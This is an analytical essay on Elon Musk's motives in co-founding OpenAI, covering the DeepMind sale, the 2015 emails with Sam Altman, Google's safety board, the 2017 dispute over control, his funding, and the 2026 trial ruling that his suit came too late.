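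Neither complaint's account of the sale mentions that Musk owned DeepMind shares or that he made millions from them. The first complaint follows Isaacson's biography closely and quotes its words about the dinners, so the complaint and the biography shouldn't count as separate confirmations of the story.

Page's insult is a poor explanation for OpenAI's founding, whichever date is right. If he made the remark in 2013, according to Isaacson and the first complaint, Musk didn't back a lab until two years later, and only after Altman wrote to him. If Page made it in July 2015, as Metz and colleagues report, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan.

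### From the sale to the launch

Five months after the sale, Musk told CNBC that he didn't know what anyone could do about dangerous AI. For the next year he mostly pursued discussion and regulation. In February 2015 Altman wrote publicly that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and the next month he asked Musk to help draft an open letter to the US government about AI.

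Hassabis heard about the letter from several people and wrote to Musk in April. Musk argued that regulation might speed up AI in the long run, because without it an AI could do great harm and governments might then ban the research. Five days after writing to Musk, Hassabis announced the first meeting of the safety board that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind.

On 25 May Altman sent Musk a different idea. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be better "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. Musk answered two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

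Altman followed up on 24 June with a plan for a lab of seven to ten people and a five-person governing group made up of Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

Musk was a member of the safety board and hosted its meeting at SpaceX that August. In his first complaint, he says the meeting convinced him that the board was a façade meant to slow down regulation. The timing of Hassabis's announcement gives that suspicion some support. But Google had owed DeepMind's founders a safety board for more than a year, and Hassabis may have mentioned it because they were discussing regulation.

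Musk agreed to back Altman's plan for a new lab more than a month before Google's safety board met, so his disappointment with the board can't have been the reason, though it may have made him more determined. He had also already agreed to help set up a competitor when he hosted the board. If he didn't tell the others at the meeting, Hassabis had good reason to feel used.

By autumn the plan was concrete. Musk told Altman in October that governance was critical because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. On 20 November he suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's guide to the trial exhibits, reports that he favoured a pure non-profit after a call with Brockman that month. So the non-profit form came from Altman, and Musk wavered over it before the launch. In December 2016 he wrote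 that it might have been a mistake, because a non-profit lacked urgency.

In the same November exchange, Musk proposed calling the lab "Freemind" to mark it as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". This is the best evidence that he was thinking about DeepMind when he committed to the lab, because he was writing to an ally when no lawsuit was in prospect, and he kept writing this way for years. In February 2016 he told Brockman and Altman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". That month he also thought DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

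These emails are about DeepMind and Hassabis more than Page. When Musk tried to stop the sale, he objected to Page controlling AI. By December 2018 he was complaining that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis". Keeping DeepMind independent would not have removed any danger from Hassabis, but the company would have been short of money and computers, and Musk would still have been a shareholder. He would have had less to fear and less reason to pay for a rival.

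### Resentment or a wish for control

According to Mallaby's biography, which reflects Hassabis's view, Musk resented losing DeepMind to Google and used what he heard at the safety board to help build a competitor.

The resentment is plausible. Musk had personally appealed to Hassabis and lost, and his later emails show a fixation on him. Altman and Zilis kept passing him news and gossip about Hassabis until at least 2019. But Musk would also have wanted the gossip if he sincerely feared what Hassabis might build. He had been worried about AI before DeepMind turned him down, so resentment could have added to his motives without being the main one.

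The claim about the safety board is weaker. Musk could have learned how far DeepMind had got, which might have encouraged him to spend more on OpenAI. However, the plan for OpenAI already existed, and the 2015 emails in *OpenAI Email Archives* never mention the meeting. Hassabis is also not a neutral source, because he had lost recruits to OpenAI.

OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that Musk wanted control. Their evidence comes mostly from 2017, when the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. One proposal gave Musk 51.2% of the shares and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11% each. Musk wanted to appoint four directors and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. Brockman and Sutskever emailed him that he could end up with absolute control over AGI. They wrote that OpenAI existed partly to stop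 Hassabis from becoming an AGI dictator, so it made no sense to create a structure in which Musk could become one.

According to PBS, Musk answered in court that new investors would have diluted his stake, as they had at Tesla, where he now holds about 15%. Founders' stakes are diluted this way at most start-ups, but that would not have reassured anyone who thought the first few years would decide who controlled AGI.

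Still, what Musk wanted in 2017 is limited evidence of what he wanted in 2015. In June 2015 he accepted a structure in which he would be one of five people with a say, and until November he seems to have hoped to keep his involvement fairly quiet. He more likely came to want control as OpenAI grew and he lost confidence in how the others were running it.

In early 2018 Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google and backed a plan to attach it to Tesla. When he left the board that February, he told Zilis that he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. Musk seems to have thought that only he could keep Google in check, which would explain why he was willing to weaken one of its few competitors. In November 2018 he told Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and was trying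 to build one through Tesla instead. Newell had no part in the dispute, so it is hard to dismiss Musk's worry about Google as a cover story.

### Would OpenAI have existed without him?

Altman had the idea for OpenAI, and he had a spare building and Y Combinator's lawyers. Brockman did much of the early recruiting. Altman told the jury that he gave $3.75 million when the non-profit started, and that he and the other co-founders put in significant time and effort, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. They would probably have started some kind of AI lab without Musk.

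It would have been much poorer at first. Musk gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, as Newsday (2026) reported. His first complaint puts the total at more than $44 million by September 2020, and in 2023 he posted that he had given about $100 million, which nothing else supports. OpenAI says it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. So he provided about a third of the non-profit's money over its life, but a larger part of it early on, when it was hardest to find. (His estimated proceeds from DeepMind would have covered between a third and a half of the $38 million.)

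OpenAI might not have managed without Musk even though it had other donors, because some of them may have given only after seeing his name. In October 2015 Altman told Musk that Gates hadn't committed yet and that Mark Zuckerberg probably wouldn't, since he had his own lab. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. He never had to give close to that much, but the promise made a tiny lab look like a serious competitor.

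This mattered most on launch day, when Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counter-offers to OpenAI's recruits. He asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day, OpenAI added $100,000 to the founding team's $175,000 salaries. Musk also claims that his phone call persuaded Sutskever to leave Google. In the emails, Musk offered to call anyone who was unsure, and less than an hour later Altman reported that Sutskever had given his word. The emails don't show whether Musk made the call.

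Without Musk, Altman would probably have had a smaller lab inside Y Combinator, and Google might have hired away its best people before the lab started. The lab might still have grown into something like OpenAI, but its chances would have been much worse.

### The trial and Musk's second thoughts

The jury never considered any of this. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, its nine members found that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026).

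The jurors answered only the questions on the verdict form about the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026), so the court did not rule on why Musk founded OpenAI or whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed its mission. The defendants said Musk sued to help xAI, but that concerns his motive in 2024, not 2015. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In late July, The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) still described the appeal as something he intended to do.

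That month Musk told The Economist that his plan had partly backfired. Former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic, which he now considered the leader in AI, so Google had two strong competitors instead of the one he had intended. In the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he says this had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention".
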